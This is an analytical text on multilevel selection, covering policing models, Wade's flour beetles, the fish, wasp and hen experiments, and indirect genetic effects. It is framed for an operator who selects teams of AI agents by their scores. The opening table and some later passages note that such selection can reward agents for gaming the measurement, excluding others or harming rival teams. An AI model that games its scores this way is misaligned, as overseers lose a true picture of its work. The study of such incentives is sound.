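| Exclusion | Keeps group-mates away from a resource | Positive if the resource was overused, negative if the outsiders would have added to the score | Positive |
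| Hostility to other groups | Lowers the scores of rival groups | Positive if the operator ranks groups against one another | Negative if the attacker alone bears the cost |
| Takeover by one type | Displaces every other type in its group | Positive if groups of that type score well | Positive until the takeover is complete, then zero |
| Gaming the measurement | Raises the recorded score without the result the operator wanted | Positive | Negative if gaming costs the agent something, positive if it saves effort |

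Selection by group results can reward hostility even when it lowers every team's score. Suppose two teams would each score 50, and a member of one gives up one point of its own team's score to cut the other's by ten. The attacker's team wins 49 to 40 and the operator copies it, although the combined score has dropped from 100 to 89. Judging each team against a fixed standard would reduce this incentive, provided that failed teams were not replaced with copies of their rivals.

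Groups can game almost any criterion. In the first model, founders that hid their young on counting day would make their group look small even if no member bred less or ate another. The between-group term would still be positive, because it depends on which groups the operator copies.

Exploitation usually lowers a group's output, and there is good experimental evidence of this in water striders. Eldakar and Gallup (2011), in *The Group-Level Consequences of Sexual Conflict in Multigroup Populations*, scored 30 wild-caught males for aggression. They then put five males and five females in each of six pools, three with milder males and three with more aggressive ones. Over three weeks they recorded matings, eggs, hatching and the survival of young, and used these to project how many adults each pool would produce. The projected total was 102.1 adults for the milder pools and 32.3 for the aggressive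 pools.

Within a pool, however, more aggressive males had an advantage. Eldakar and Gallup divided each pool's output among its males in proportion to their matings, then applied contextual analysis. A male's own aggression predicted higher fitness, with a standardised coefficient of 0.393, while the average aggression in its pool predicted lower fitness, at −0.485. Males of middling aggression did best overall. The estimate for pools is less secure than the one for males because it rests on only six pools. Nobody bred from the better pools to see whether later generations became milder.

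Their result also illustrates how much the choice of criterion matters. Keeping the most productive pools would have worked against the aggressive males, whereas keeping the smallest populations would have favoured them between pools as well as within them.

### When suppression helps the group

Suppression can raise output if it falls on members who would otherwise damage the group. Frank (2003), in *Repression of Competition and the Evolution of Cooperation*, describes a model in which every individual has a level of competitiveness, z, and a level of policing, a. Its fitness is

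w = (1 − ca − dz) × [ā + (1 − ā)z/z̄] × [1 − (1 − ā)z̄],

where a bar marks a group average. The first factor is the individual's vigour after it has paid for policing, at a cost of c per unit, and for competing, at a cost of d. The second is its share of the group's resources. Policing ensures that a fraction ā of them is divided fairly, and members compete for the rest. The third is the success of the whole group, which falls as unpoliced competition increases.

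Start with no policing and let competing be free, so that a and d are both zero. A more competitive individual takes a bigger share of a smaller total. How much smaller depends on r, its relatedness to the group, counting itself as a member. When an individual's z rises by one unit, the group average rises by r. The gain and the loss balance when

(1 − r)(1 − z)/z = r,

which gives z = 1 − r. The group's success is then equal to r. In a group of ten unrelated individuals r is 0.1, so competition destroys nine-tenths of what the group could have produced. In a group of near-copies with r at 0.9 it destroys only a tenth, because the members restrain themselves.

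Policing can spread from nothing when c, the amount a member gives up to police, is less than 1 − r. This means c must be below 0.9 among the unrelated ten and below 0.1 among the near-copies. Frank's model therefore predicts restraint where group members are alike and policing where they are not. Unrelated members gain so much from suppressing each other's competition that those who police are better off even when they give up a lot to do it.

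In *The evolution of competition and policing*, Brandvain and Wade (2007) put the same fitness function into an explicit genetic model, with families as the groups, and calculated the between-group and within-group terms. Selection between families favours costly policing and opposes competitiveness, while selection within families does the reverse. Policing thus evolves in the same way as altruism. Selection between families opposes competitiveness twice as strongly when the members are full siblings as when they are half siblings.

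They also found many stable mixtures in which police coexist with "civilians" that do no policing. The population can move from these towards the optimum that Frank calculated, but the number of generations this takes is on the order of the inverse square of the mutation rate, or around a million at one mutation per thousand copies. An operator who stops after fifty rounds would probably get whichever mixture happened to arise early.

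A policed group and a restrained group can have the same success but very different members. If competitiveness is 0.3 and nobody polices, the third factor in Frank's equation is 0.7. It is also 0.7 if competitiveness is 1.5 and policing is 0.8. Without policing, the restrained group would be unaffected, but the other group's success would fall below zero and it would collapse. The example is artificial, but Frank did find that when competing is only a small burden, policing can lead individuals to invest more in competitiveness, because much of their effort goes into evading the police. He compares these individuals to deep-sea fish, which burst when brought to the surface.

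Restraint and policing can also occur together. *The Evolution of Collective Restraint* explains restraint among plasmids (small rings of DNA that copy themselves inside bacteria) in terms of policing and obedience. An obedient plasmid limits its own copying, but it might copy itself more if the policing stopped.

In a version of Frank's model where individuals differ in resources, policing uses a smaller share of a strong individual's resources than of a weak one's. Even small differences lead the strong to do most of the policing and the weak to stop. A team policed this way could score well whether its strongest members used their position to prevent overuse or to keep the harvest for themselves.

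Sometimes policing takes the form of expulsion. Frank models this with two periods. In the first, cooperators can pay to expel selfish members, and in the second, those who remain enjoy a more cooperative group. Starting from a population with no policing, expulsion spreads if

c < K(d − r)/(1 − d),

where c is now the cost of expelling, d is the cost of cooperating and K is the weight of the second period relative to the first. With d at 0.5 and r at 0.1, expulsion spreads at any cost below 0.8 if the two periods count equally, but only below 0.2 if the second counts a quarter as much. An operator who breaks up teams soon after each expulsion therefore removes most of the reason for it. In the harvest model, by contrast, the insiders profit at once, and it makes no difference to them whether the agents they shut out were selfish.

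Honeybee workers are the best-known example of policing in nature, and it is not clear that their policing makes the colony more productive. Workers can't mate, but they can lay unfertilised eggs that develop into males, and other workers eat many of these eggs. A worker's relatedness to the queen's sons is 0.5. Its relatedness to other workers' sons is 1/4 + 1/(2n), where n is the effective number of males the queen has mated with. If she has mated once, this comes to 0.75, and a worker passes on more of its genes by leaving the eggs alone. But honeybee queens mate many times, and with ten mates the figure falls to 0.3, so a worker passes on more of its genes when the queen's sons replace those of other workers.

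Worker policing therefore spreads when it moves reproduction from one class of individuals to a more closely related one, even if the colony's total output stays the same. Workers blocked from breeding might put more effort into the colony and so raise its output. Frank considered this possible but knew of no direct evidence for it in 2003. The existence of policing does not show that it evolved because policed colonies did better.

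### Ways of making group-mates equal

Selection within a group requires differences in success between its members, which can be removed without any member policing another. In most sexually reproducing organisms, each chromosome of a pair has an equal chance of entering an egg or sperm cell. Neither can outcompete its partner, so each does better only if the whole organism leaves more offspring. An operator imposes the same rule by copying every member of a winning team the same number of times.

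Clarke (2016), in *Multi-Level Selection and the Explanatory Value of Mathematical Decompositions*, distinguishes several such interventions and examines how each affects the Price terms. In the earlier example of two ten-agent teams, with nine contributors in team A and one in team B, the operator could intervene by giving every member its team's average number of copies, taking ten copies away from every free-rider, or sorting the agents so that all the contributors are in one team.

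| Intervention | Between-group term | Within-group term | Average copies per agent | Rise in contributors' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6 | −0.9 | 15 | 4.7 points |
| Equal shares within each team | 1.6 | 0 | 15 | 10.7 points |
| Fine of ten copies per free-rider | 3.2 | 0 | 10 | 32 points |
| Sorting like with like | 2.5 | 0 | 15 | 16.7 points |

All three interventions bring the within-group term to zero, but only equal shares leave the between-group term unchanged. Fines help contributors most, because they fall mainly on the team with the most free-riders. They also destroy copies, cutting team A's output from 190 to 180 and team B's from 110 to 20. If the operator scores teams by total output, a team that starts fining its free-riders will score lower than an otherwise identical team that doesn't, at least until the free-riders disappear or begin to contribute.

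The operator could also make the agents alike, for example by having every member of team A contribute with a probability of 0.9 and every member of team B with a probability of 0.1. Here that gives the same figures as equal shares. Clarke shows that making the agents alike can change the between-group term as well when fitness does not rise linearly with the trait. He also considers the opposite intervention, which removes the between-group term by raising or lowering the fitness of all members of a group by the same amount until every group is equally fit.

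Equal sharing works only for what Clarke calls subtractable resources, such as food, where whatever one member uses is no longer available to the others. A channel that beavers dig to the river bank is not subtractable, because one beaver's use of it doesn't stop the others from using it. For subtractable resources, he argues, the within-group term is useful because it measures how much difference it would make if selfish members could no longer take more than their share. It does not measure the effect of punishment or sorting, because these also change the between-group term.

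In the second model, whatever one agent harvests is no longer available to the others. If the operator divided the excluding team's 18 units equally, all five agents would get 3.6, the same as under restraint. The insiders would then have no reason to exclude anyone unless doing so raised the total.

### When a group behaves like a single agent

People often speak of a successful group as if it had a goal of its own. Gardner and Grafen, in *Capturing the superorganism* (2009), worked out when this is justified. They treat the group as an agent whose strategy is its collective behaviour and whose goal is to reproduce as much as possible. They then use six tests to compare what such an agent would do with what selection does. For example, no trait should change in frequency once every group is behaving optimally, and if all groups fall equally short of the optimum, at least one new variant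 should be able to spread.

Groups of identical copies pass all six tests. Groups whose members differ but all have the same expected reproduction pass four. They fail the test about new variants and the test that a stable population must be optimal, because a better way of running the group may require several variants in the same group, and rare variants seldom occur together. If members differ and can also compete to reproduce, the group is not guaranteed to pass any of the six.

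Gardner and Grafen conclude that policing is not itself an adaptation of the group. A group can count as an agent only once something has stopped its members from competing, so policing has to come first, and it must have originated because it benefited the individuals who did it. This is compatible with Brandvain and Wade's finding that selection between groups favours policing, because Gardner and Grafen use "group adaptation" for something stronger than a response to between-group selection. They require the trait to have evolved under a process that works towards the group's maximum success, which is possible only when within-group selection is absent or negligible.

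The 2009 theory assumed that all members of a group belong to one class, so it did not cover the original "superorganisms", insect colonies with a queen and workers. *A formal theory of group-level adaptation for obligate eusociality* (Twyman and Gardner, 2026) extends it to colonies where one queen reproduces and all workers are sterile. These colonies pass all six tests, whether the queen's genes, the workers' genes or both determine what the colony does. If the workers' genes have any influence, the workers must be at least slightly related to the queen, because otherwise a worker's useful trait cannot pass to the next generation. The result no longer holds if workers lay eggs or a second queen breeds.

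The same condition would apply if the operator copied only the leader of a team of AI agents. Selection could improve the other members' behaviour only if the leader carried some of the settings that produce it.

Twyman and Gardner also introduce new variants as whole groups, whereas the earlier theory introduced them as single individuals. They suggest that this change could allow groups with equal reproduction to pass the two tests they had failed. The assumption is reasonable for an operator, who can design a complete new team and enter it alongside the others. Hostility between teams is harder to fit into either theory, because both assume that one group's behaviour affects another's success only through a general limit on numbers.

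There is some disagreement about which groups are the clearest case of having no scope for selection. Okasha and Paternotte (2012), in *Group Adaptation, Formal Darwinism and Contextual Analysis*, point out that "no scope for selection" can mean that no existing gene will change in frequency, or that no gene would do so even if further neutral differences arose. Whether identical copies or equal reproduction is the better example depends on the meaning. For example, a group of five identical agents, two of which never get to eat or reproduce, fits the first meaning because there are no differences for selection to act on. It doesn't fit the second, because if a neutral difference arose between those two and the other three, the version carried by the three would take over.

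These theories don't require a group's members to fare equally well. A colony with one breeding queen and thousands of sterile workers qualifies as a single agent, and so can a team of copies that shuts out two of its members. In the harvest model, a team can earn at most 18. If the operator scores teams by their total and copies whole teams, a population in which half the teams reach 18 by restraint and half by exclusion will keep that split, apart from chance changes.

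## Beetles, fish and wasps selected for population size

The red flour beetle, *Tribolium castaneum*, lives its whole life in flour. Adults eat eggs and pupae, and larvae eat eggs. A beetle population can therefore stay small because its members lay few eggs or because they eat one another's young. The arithmetic suggests that cannibals should outcompete beetles that lay few eggs, and a 1970s experiment on flour beetles came close to testing this.

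### Wade's selected lines

Michael Wade, a biologist then at the University of Chicago, published the first results in 1976 in *Group selections among laboratory populations of Tribolium*, followed by longer papers in 1977 and 1979. For each of four treatments, he set up 48 vials of flour with 16 adult beetles in each. After 37 days, roughly the time a beetle takes to grow from egg to adult, he counted the adults in every vial. He then started 48 new vials with 16 adults each and discarded the remaining beetles. He repeated this cycle nine times. The treatments differed only in which vials supplied the beetles for the new vials.

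| Treatment | Source of the next 48 vials | What can change the beetles |
|---|---|---|
| High | The fullest vial founds as many new vials as it can, then the next fullest, and so on | Selection for large populations, plus everything below |
| Low | The same, starting from the emptiest vial | Selection for small populations, plus everything below |
| Random extinction | The same, with vials drawn by lot | Extinction and refounding without any preference, plus everything below |
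| Control | Every vial founds one new vial | Selection within vials, chance and inbreeding |

All 16 founders of a new vial came from a single old one, so this was a propagule pool, and no beetles moved between vials. The experiment included a random treatment because discarding vials changes a population even when they are chosen at random. A few vials leave many daughter vials, and daughters of the same vial resemble each other. Wade found that random extinction turned a large part of the variation in adult numbers into differences between vials of different parentage, which selection between groups can act on.

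The selected lines diverged from the controls within three or four cycles and at times differed from them by more than 200 per cent. After nine cycles, according to *The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor*, the high lines averaged 178 adults and the low lines 20. Over the same period, the controls fell from more than 200 adults to nearly 50.

Nine cycles of breeding from the fullest vials did not make populations larger than they were at the start. The controls shrank, and the high lines ended up larger than the controls only because they avoided most of that decline.

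### Where the two levels of selection agreed

Every control vial left exactly one successor, so selection between vials could not have caused the decline. Wade attributed it to individual selection within vials, which can favour cannibals even as the number of adults falls.

Inbreeding is another possible cause. Baer, Travis and Higgins (2000), in *Experimental evolution in Heterandria formosa, a livebearing fish*, cite later work by Wade and David McCauley in which inbreeding lowered beetle numbers generally. With 16 founders per vial, nine cycles give an expected inbreeding coefficient of 1 − (31/32)⁹, or about 25 per cent, the same as for the offspring of a brother and sister. But the high lines also had 16 founders per vial in every cycle and still ended at 178, so inbreeding alone can't explain the results. Some of the high lines' advantage may have come from selecting vials whose beetles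 happened to carry fewer harmful genes.

If Wade was right about the controls, selection within groups and selection between groups worked in the same direction in the low lines and in opposite directions in the high lines. The high lines are therefore better evidence that selection between groups can be strong, because there it had to overcome a force that reduced the controls by three-quarters. The low lines could have shrunk considerably without selection between groups.

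Even so, the high lines ended up further from the controls, at more than three times their size, than the low lines, at about two-fifths. The founding rule probably explains part of this difference. A vial with 200 adults has enough to found twelve new vials, so four such vials can supply all 48, while a vial with 20 adults has enough for only one. As the low lines shrank, Wade had to use nearly every vial, which left little selection between them.

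In their 1980 experiment, Wade and McCauley varied the number of founders and found a clear difference between selecting for small populations and selecting for large ones. In Baer and colleagues' summary, group heritability after one round of selection for small populations was about 0.7 with 24 founders and 1.0 with 48. Selection for large populations produced no response in groups of those sizes and worked only with 6 or 12 founders. Baer and colleagues warn that the failure in the larger groups might have been a fluke, but it is what one would expect if selection within populations opposes selection for large ones. The smallest groups would also have differed more by chance.

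### How the small populations stayed small

Wade also assayed nine traits that might explain the differences in number, including fecundity, development time, body weight and several kinds of cannibalism. The high lines did better than the controls on every trait that should raise adult numbers, except for larvae eating eggs. Surprisingly, the low lines also matched or beat the controls on every trait on average, yet they had far fewer adults.

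Five of the nine traits varied significantly among the low populations. Some of these populations ate more of their young than the controls did, while others laid fewer eggs or took longer to mature. These different weaknesses cancelled out when the populations were averaged together. Wade's explanation was that a population can become small in many ways, and that selecting for smallness had produced several of them.

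The beetles came from the same stock, lived in the same flour and were selected by the same group criterion, but they met it in different ways, which matters more than the size of the response. Low fecundity counts as restraint if the word covers any limit on an individual's own reproduction, but a beetle may lay few eggs simply because it is inbred and unhealthy. Low fecundity can also persist in a vial simply because most of the 16 founders happened to carry genes for it.

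Slow development could make a population look small temporarily. Wade counted only adults on day 37, so the count left out any beetle that was still a pupa. A vial of slow developers might have held as many adults as any other a week later. Anyone who scores groups on a fixed date should expect something similar.

The traits may not be independent either. *Tribolium beetles as a model system in evolution and ecology*, a review of laboratory work, notes that variation in productivity and cannibalism can itself change development time and pupal weight. Baer and colleagues, reviewing the later beetle papers, including Wade's 1979 paper, single out larvae eating eggs as the behaviour through which population size evolved. So cannibalism was probably the most important mechanism across the whole series of experiments, though it doesn't describe every small population in the first one.

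Flour beetle populations selected only for low productivity also did more harm to a competing species. Wade (1980), in *Group Selection, Population Growth Rate, and Competitive Ability in the Flour Beetles*, took populations that he had selected for high or low productivity and made them share flour with a related species, *Tribolium confusum*. The low-productivity populations reduced the rival's production of new adults the most, and the high-productivity populations reduced it the least. About half of the low-productivity populations produced more adults with the competitor present than without it. One explanation, which would fit the cannibalism, is that beetles that eat many eggs also eat the rival's eggs and benefit from the extra food.

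### The retelling in "The Tragedy of Group Selectionism"

Most people outside biology who know of the experiment know it from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI risk. His 2007 essay *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism* uses it to argue against Wynne-Edwards and his allies. Yudkowsky argues that they started with a pleasing picture of animals living within the limits of their resources, then looked for a process that would produce it. If they had asked neutrally what selection for small populations would favour, he argues, they would have thought of animals eating each other's young long before voluntary restraint.

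The essay also argues, from a form of Hamilton's rule, that the process was unlikely to work in the wild. One simulation it cites uses groups of 25 in which restraint lowers fitness by 3 per cent, all-altruist groups are twice as fit as all-selfish ones, and migrants replace a fifth of those that die. The two types coexist under these conditions, but selfishness takes over completely if either the group size or the fitness loss doubles. In Yudkowsky's account, Wade therefore created extreme conditions in the laboratory that don't occur in nature, selected for small populations, and found that "the adults adapted to cannibalize eggs and larvae, especially female larvae."

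The essay is right that selecting for low numbers rewards whatever lowers them, and this is the most important point. Some of Wade's low populations became more cannibalistic than the controls, so anyone who expected only peaceful restraint would have been wrong about those populations.

But the essay adds that "of course" such selection would not favour individuals who restrained their own breeding. Wade's assays don't support so strong a claim, since other low populations had lower fecundity than the controls. The essay also leaves out the high lines and the controls. It therefore omits the finding most favourable to group selection, which is that selection between groups had held numbers up against a strong opposing force. It also omits that individual selection was already taking the controls in the same direction as the low lines.

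An edited version of *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism* cites Wade's 1976 paper for the detail about female larvae. Carlsmith, in *Deep atheism and AI risk*, checked that paper and found nothing about females. He also noticed that adults in the low lines ate eggs and larvae at lower rates than those in the controls, and at about the same rates as those in the high lines. He wondered whether Yudkowsky had a different paper in mind.

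Carlsmith reads the averages correctly, but the averages alone would mislead in the opposite direction, because some low populations did eat more of their young. His doubt about the females seems justified. Wade also measured the sex ratio, and it does not appear to have varied significantly among the low populations, as it should have if some of them were eating mostly daughters. There isn't much reason to expect such a preference either. With a census every 37 days, eating a female larva removes one adult from the count, just as eating a male does. Any further effect would come only in the next cycle, when the vial might have fewer females to lay eggs. Unless someone finds another source, it is best to treat "especially female larvae" as a mistake.

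### Fish that did not respond

Baer and colleagues tried to repeat the beetle result in a vertebrate, the least killifish, which is 12 to 30 millimetres long and bears live young. They collected about a thousand fish from a river in Florida and another thousand from the Savannah River in South Carolina, and started 29 tanks with 15 males and 15 females each. They used the tanks with the most and the fewest fish to found eight lines of four tanks each, and selected four lines for large populations and four for small. Every six weeks they counted the fish and kept two tanks from each line, those with the most fish in the large-population lines and those with the fewest in the small-population lines. They then mixed the fish from the two tanks and divided them among four tanks again.

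After six rounds, the lines selected for large populations averaged about 160 fish per tank, and those selected for small populations averaged about 143. Chance could easily have produced a difference of this size. The mean group heritability was −0.023, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.113 to 0.068.

The experiment was small, so Baer and colleagues simulated it a thousand times at each of several heritabilities to test how much it could have missed. With a true heritability of 0.4, fewer than 5 per cent of runs gave a response as weak as the one they observed, but with 0.3, 13 per cent did. A heritability of about 0.1 fitted the data best. The result is therefore good evidence that the fish were unlike the beetles selected for small size, which had heritabilities of 0.7 or more, but it doesn't show that population size in these fish has no heritability.

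Part of the trouble was that Baer and colleagues mixed fish from the winning tanks in a migrant pool to avoid inbreeding. New tanks received about 44 fish on average, counting juveniles. By Slatkin's formula, if a gene variant has a frequency of 50% in the pool, its frequency in groups of that size has a standard deviation of only about 5 percentage points. The mixing spread whatever had made the winning tanks special evenly over all four new ones, and the differences at the next census were mostly due to chance.

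Fish lines that grew in one round also tended to shrink in the next. A census taken just after a burst of births would find a tank crowded with juveniles, and six weeks later the same tank would hold many young females that had not yet given birth. The pattern could also pass from mothers to daughters, since females raised in crowded tanks have fewer and larger young. In either case, a tank that did well in one round would tend to do badly in the next, which could make group heritability negative. Baer and colleagues mention that beetles responded better when Wade and Goodnight selected every second generation than when they selected every generation or every third.

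Baer and colleagues suspect that the main reason is behavioural. Flour beetles have heritable differences in how they treat each other's eggs, and the fish may have had nothing comparable. The two experiments also differed in the direction of selection within groups. In the fish, the fuller of the two surviving tanks supplied more of the mixed fish, so individual selection reinforced the breeding for large numbers and opposed the breeding for small ones. In the beetles, it had done the reverse.

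Beetles had more genetic variation for selection to act on. *Population differentiation and the correlation among traits at the population level* reports significant genetic variance in population size in both *Tribolium castaneum* and *Tribolium confusum*, and also in the beetles' emigration rate.

### Wasps that did better alone

Dimond (2014), in *Three Perspectives on Multilevel Selection*, avoided the mixing. Dimond studied *Nasonia vitripennis*, a small wasp that lays its eggs in fly pupae, where the larvae feed. Five mated females went into a vial with ten fly pupae for two days, and then Dimond moved each female to her own vial with two pupae. Each of three replicates had five group vials, and the one with the highest score for offspring supplied all the mated females for the next five group vials. Selection ran for five rounds. In a parallel treatment, Dimond bred from the single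 females that scored highest alone.

Selection on the groups did not raise their output. The average score in the group vials went from 20.7 to 19.1, and a change of that size would arise by chance about half the time. But when females from those vials laid eggs alone, their score rose from 131 to 160. In the parallel treatment, the score of solitary females rose from 132 to 189. When Dimond put those females in groups, the groups' score also rose, from 28.6 to 38.3, but that comparison rests on only three vials at each end and the rise was not statistically significant.

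The scores for grouped and solitary females are not comparable. Dimond divided the number of emerging wasps by the weight of the fly pupae, then again by the number of pupae the wasps had used. At the same yield per pupa, a vial with ten pupae therefore scores about a fifth as much as a vial with two. This second division accounts for most of the sixfold difference Dimond reports between solitary and grouped females. It does not affect the changes over time within one kind of vial.

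The wasps seem to have become more productive but lost the gain whenever other wasps were present. Interference between females laying in the same pupae might explain the loss. However, the experiment had no unselected line for comparison, so the wasps may simply have been adapting to the laboratory. In that case, neither treatment shows a response to the experimenter's choices.

The proportion of males did rise in the group vials of the group-selected wasps, but it did not change significantly in the other three combinations of treatment and housing. Dimond had predicted more males, because *Nasonia* females adjust the sex of their offspring to their circumstances. When several females lay in one place, a son can mate with the daughters of other females, so extra sons give a mother more grandchildren than they would if she laid alone. The score counted sons and daughters alike, so competition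 between mothers could shift the ratio without lowering the score. The evidence for the shift is not strong, however. Its p-value was 0.02, and with four such comparisons there is about an 8 per cent chance that at least one would have a p-value that low by luck. Females also seem to respond to whether they have met other females before, so the change may have been behavioural rather than genetic.

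Dimond adds that five wasps in a vial don't count as a group under some definitions, in which case the experiment did not involve group selection. That objection matters little here, because the question is what happens when someone scores and culls groups. Dimond scored each vial as a whole, and four out of every five contributed nothing to the next round.

| | Beetles | Fish | Wasps |
|---|---|---|---|
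| Groups in each line | 48 | 4 | 5 |
| Founders of a group | 16 adults | About 44 fish of all ages | 5 mated females |
| Where founders came from | One old group | Two old groups, mixed | One old group |
| Rounds | 9 | 6 | 5 |
| Direction of selection | Up and down | Up and down | Up only |
| Change in number | Large in both directions | None detected | None detected |

### Moths that ate fewer of their neighbours

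Cannibalism can also decline when nobody scores groups. Mike Boots, Volker Rudolf and colleagues showed this in *Experimental evidence that local interactions select against selfish behaviour* (2021), a study of the Indian meal moth, whose larvae live in stored grain and often eat each other. Populations living in thicker food, which kept larvae from moving far from where they hatched, evolved lower rates of cannibalism than populations whose larvae could move more freely. The experiment followed up on a theory paper that Boots and Rudolf published in 2010, according to SciTechDaily.

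Larvae that can't go far meet mostly their own siblings. Full siblings have a relatedness of one half, so under Hamilton's rule selection favours eating one only if the meal increases the eater's own reproduction by more than half of what the victim's would have been. Selection favours eating an unrelated larva if the meal adds anything at all.

Wade's beetles also lived among relatives, increasingly so as the cycles went on, but this would have protected them less from cannibalism than it protected the moths. Beetles wander through the flour, so a cannibal's victims were probably no more closely related to it than any other beetle in the vial. The survivors that gained from the extra room were as closely related to it as the dead. In the moths, the larvae that a cannibal could reach were closer kin than those it would compete with later, so thicker food reduced the benefit of cannibalism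 to the individual. Selecting beetles for small populations made cannibalism benefit the group as well.

### How often groups respond

Charles Goodnight, a student of Wade's, and Lori Stevens reviewed the experiments for the *American Naturalist* in 1997. According to ProSocial World, the review concluded that group selection had worked in every laboratory experiment on it. Three years later, Baer and colleagues described their own result as the first documented general failure of group selection for population size.

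The failures do little to weaken the claim that selection between groups can work. Wade's beetles responded strongly and quickly, in an experiment with many more groups than either of the later experiments that failed. But the failures do show that not every experiment succeeds, so an experimenter who culls groups cannot count on a result. There was already reason to doubt that a response was guaranteed in 1997, because Wade and McCauley's experiment, which can be counted as a success, had found no response in beetles selected for large populations when groups began with 24 or 48 adults.

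*MULTILEVEL SELECTION WITH KIN AND NON-KIN GROUPS, EXPERIMENTAL RESULTS WITH JAPANESE QUAIL* lists the conditions that favour group selection, citing Goodnight and Stevens among others. Groups should be small and made up of relatives, they should exchange few migrants, and failed groups should die out completely. The fish experiment, which found no response, broke some of these conditions by mixing large groups. The wasp experiment met most of them and also found no response. The conditions help create and preserve differences between groups, but they can't guarantee that those differences include inherited ones that affect the score.

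In a larger and more recent count, *Abundant empirical evidence of multilevel selection revealed by a bibliometric review*, Marín, Wade and colleagues (2026) found 280 studies that support selection at more than one level, 180 of them in the laboratory. According to Indiana University's *IU biologist's landmark research expands understanding of evolution and natural selection* (2026), they screened nearly 3,000 articles and kept only those with direct evidence that such selection was happening. The collection can show that the effect occurs in many kinds of organism, from viruses to humans, but not how often groups respond, because experiments in which nothing happened would not qualify. The reviewers think that some studies with null results probably also went unpublished.

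Selecting individuals instead of groups has also failed in experiments. *Experimental studies of group selection*, a review, reports cases in which individual selection had the opposite of the intended effect. Breeding from the plants with the largest leaf area produced plants with smaller leaves, and breeding from the beetles most inclined to emigrate produced lines that emigrated less. The review attributes this to inherited interactions between individuals. A plant may have large leaves partly because it shades its neighbours, and when an experimenter plants its offspring side by side, they shade each other.

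## Hens and quail selected by the output of the cage

Egg producers usually keep several hens in one cage, where the hens peck each other. The pecking can strip feathers, break skin and end in cannibalism. Producers commonly respond by dimming the lights and trimming the birds' beaks, which is painful. William Muir, a poultry geneticist at Purdue University, tried breeding instead. He scored whole cages on how long their hens lived and how many eggs they laid, so a hen that killed a cage-mate lowered her own chance of breeding.

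### Five generations of hens

In *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, Muir (1996) reports an experiment he began in 1982 with White Leghorns, a common egg-laying breed. He housed each sire family (hens with the same father) together in a large cage, and kept or rejected the whole family. The table compares the second and sixth generations over a year of laying.

| Measure | Generation 2 | Generation 6 |
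|---|---|---|
| Hens that died | 68% | 8.8% |
| Average days survived | 169 | 348 |
| Eggs per hen per day | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Eggs per hen housed | 91 | 237 |

"Eggs per hen housed" divides the eggs by the number of hens that started in the cage, including those that later died. Most of the improvement came from hens staying alive. If the hens had survived 348 days but still laid 0.52 eggs a day, they would have produced about 181 eggs each, so longer survival alone accounts for about 90 of the 146 extra eggs. Most of the gain in survival came by the third generation, while the rate of laying kept rising by about 4 per cent a generation.

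Muir kept an unselected control line in one-bird cages. In generation 6, 9.1 per cent of these hens died, so selected hens living together died no more often than unselected hens living alone. But this control doesn't show how unselected hens would have fared in shared cages in the same years, so better feed or management might explain some of the improvement. A later study compared the lines directly.

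### Where the violent hens came from

The evolutionary biologist David Sloan Wilson made the experiment famous. In his account for ProSocial World, Muir selected hens in two ways. Breeding from the most productive hen in each cage lowered output, because those hens were bullies, and produced "a nation of psychopaths". Output rose by 160 per cent in six generations when he bred from all the hens in the best cages. ProSocial World's *When the Strong Outbreed the Weak* (2016), an interview with Muir, opens with the same story and a photograph of three plucked hens, said to be the survivors of nine.

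The 160 per cent figure is correct, since production rose from 91 eggs to 237. But it compares the selected line with itself four generations earlier, not with hens selected individually.

*Methods to address poultry robustness and welfare issues through breeding* (Muir, Cheng and Croney, 2014) identifies the violent hens as Dekalb hens, a commercial line that the company had selected on output in single-bird cages. In the interview, Muir explains that single cages were used because nobody can tell which hen in a shared cage laid an egg. The same problem would have made it hard to pick the best hen from each cage. Muir's stock had come from an earlier sample of the Dekalb line, so he could compare three branches of one population, all with intact beaks, in cages of 12.

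| Stock | How it was bred | Deaths by 58 weeks of age |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial | By the company, on the output of hens living alone | 89% |
| Control | From the earlier sample, without selection | 54% |
| Group-selected | By Muir, on the results of family cages | 20% |

The gap between 54 and 20 per cent is better evidence for group selection than the fall from 68 to 8.8, because both lines in that comparison lived in the same kind of cage at the same time. The company's breeding had still produced the hens that laid the most eggs in single cages, where the group-selected hens came second and the controls last. In the cages of 12, the group-selected hens laid the most.

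Wilson is right that selecting individuals went with more violence, but his explanation can't be correct. The commercial hens' ancestors had no cage-mates while the company was measuring them, so they can't have been chosen as breeders for suppressing others. There was also only one commercial line, which may have diverged from the control for other reasons over the years. Muir and colleagues put the separation at 20 years, which is hard to reconcile with the 14 years between 1982 and the comparison's publication in 1996 unless the founding stock was older than the experiment.

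The popular version of the hen story has spread. *Shifting the Level of Selection in Science*, which applies the lesson to how universities reward researchers, describes the most productive hens in a coop as the nastiest. Purdue Alumnus, the university's alumni magazine, says six of nine hens died and attributes the findings to the 1996 publication, but the photographs of commercial hens in Muir, Cheng and Croney's review show cages that started with 12.

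Muir did use something closer to Wilson's first method, but on beetles. He says in the interview that for his doctorate he selected flour beetles for surviving in groups on very little food. The survivors grew fast, pupated first and ate the slower beetles.

### Indirect genetic effects

Suppose a gene makes a hen lay ten more eggs a year but also makes her peck her 11 cage-mates, each of which then lays one fewer. A breeder who compares individual hens will keep the carriers, because they lay more than their cage-mates. Once every hen is a carrier, each gains ten eggs from her own gene but loses 11 because the others peck her, so the average falls by one. A breeder who tests hens in single cages will also keep the carriers, but won't see the damage because a hen housed alone has no others to peck. This may be what happened to the commercial line.

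The ten eggs are the gene's direct effect. The egg that each cage-mate loses is an indirect genetic effect, which means an effect of one animal's genes on a trait of another. Griffing (1967), in *Selection in Reference to Biological Groups I*, added such effects to the theory of selection, under the name "associate effects". Ellen, Rodenburg and colleagues (2014), in *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare*, set out the model as animal breeders now use it. In simplified notation, the trait of animal i in a group of n is

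P_i = D_i + Σ S_j + E_i,

where D_i is the animal's own direct effect, S_j is the indirect effect of each of its n − 1 group-mates, and E_i is everything that isn't inherited. The animal's total effect on the population is its total breeding value,

T_i = D_i + (n − 1)S_i,

because it expresses its direct effect once and its indirect effect on every group-mate. For the pecking gene the total is 10 − 11 = −1.

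Let V_D be the variance of direct effects and C the covariance between an animal's direct and indirect effects. C is negative if animals that do well themselves tend to harm their group-mates. When a breeder selects individuals from groups of unrelated animals, the response depends on

V_D + (n − 1)C.

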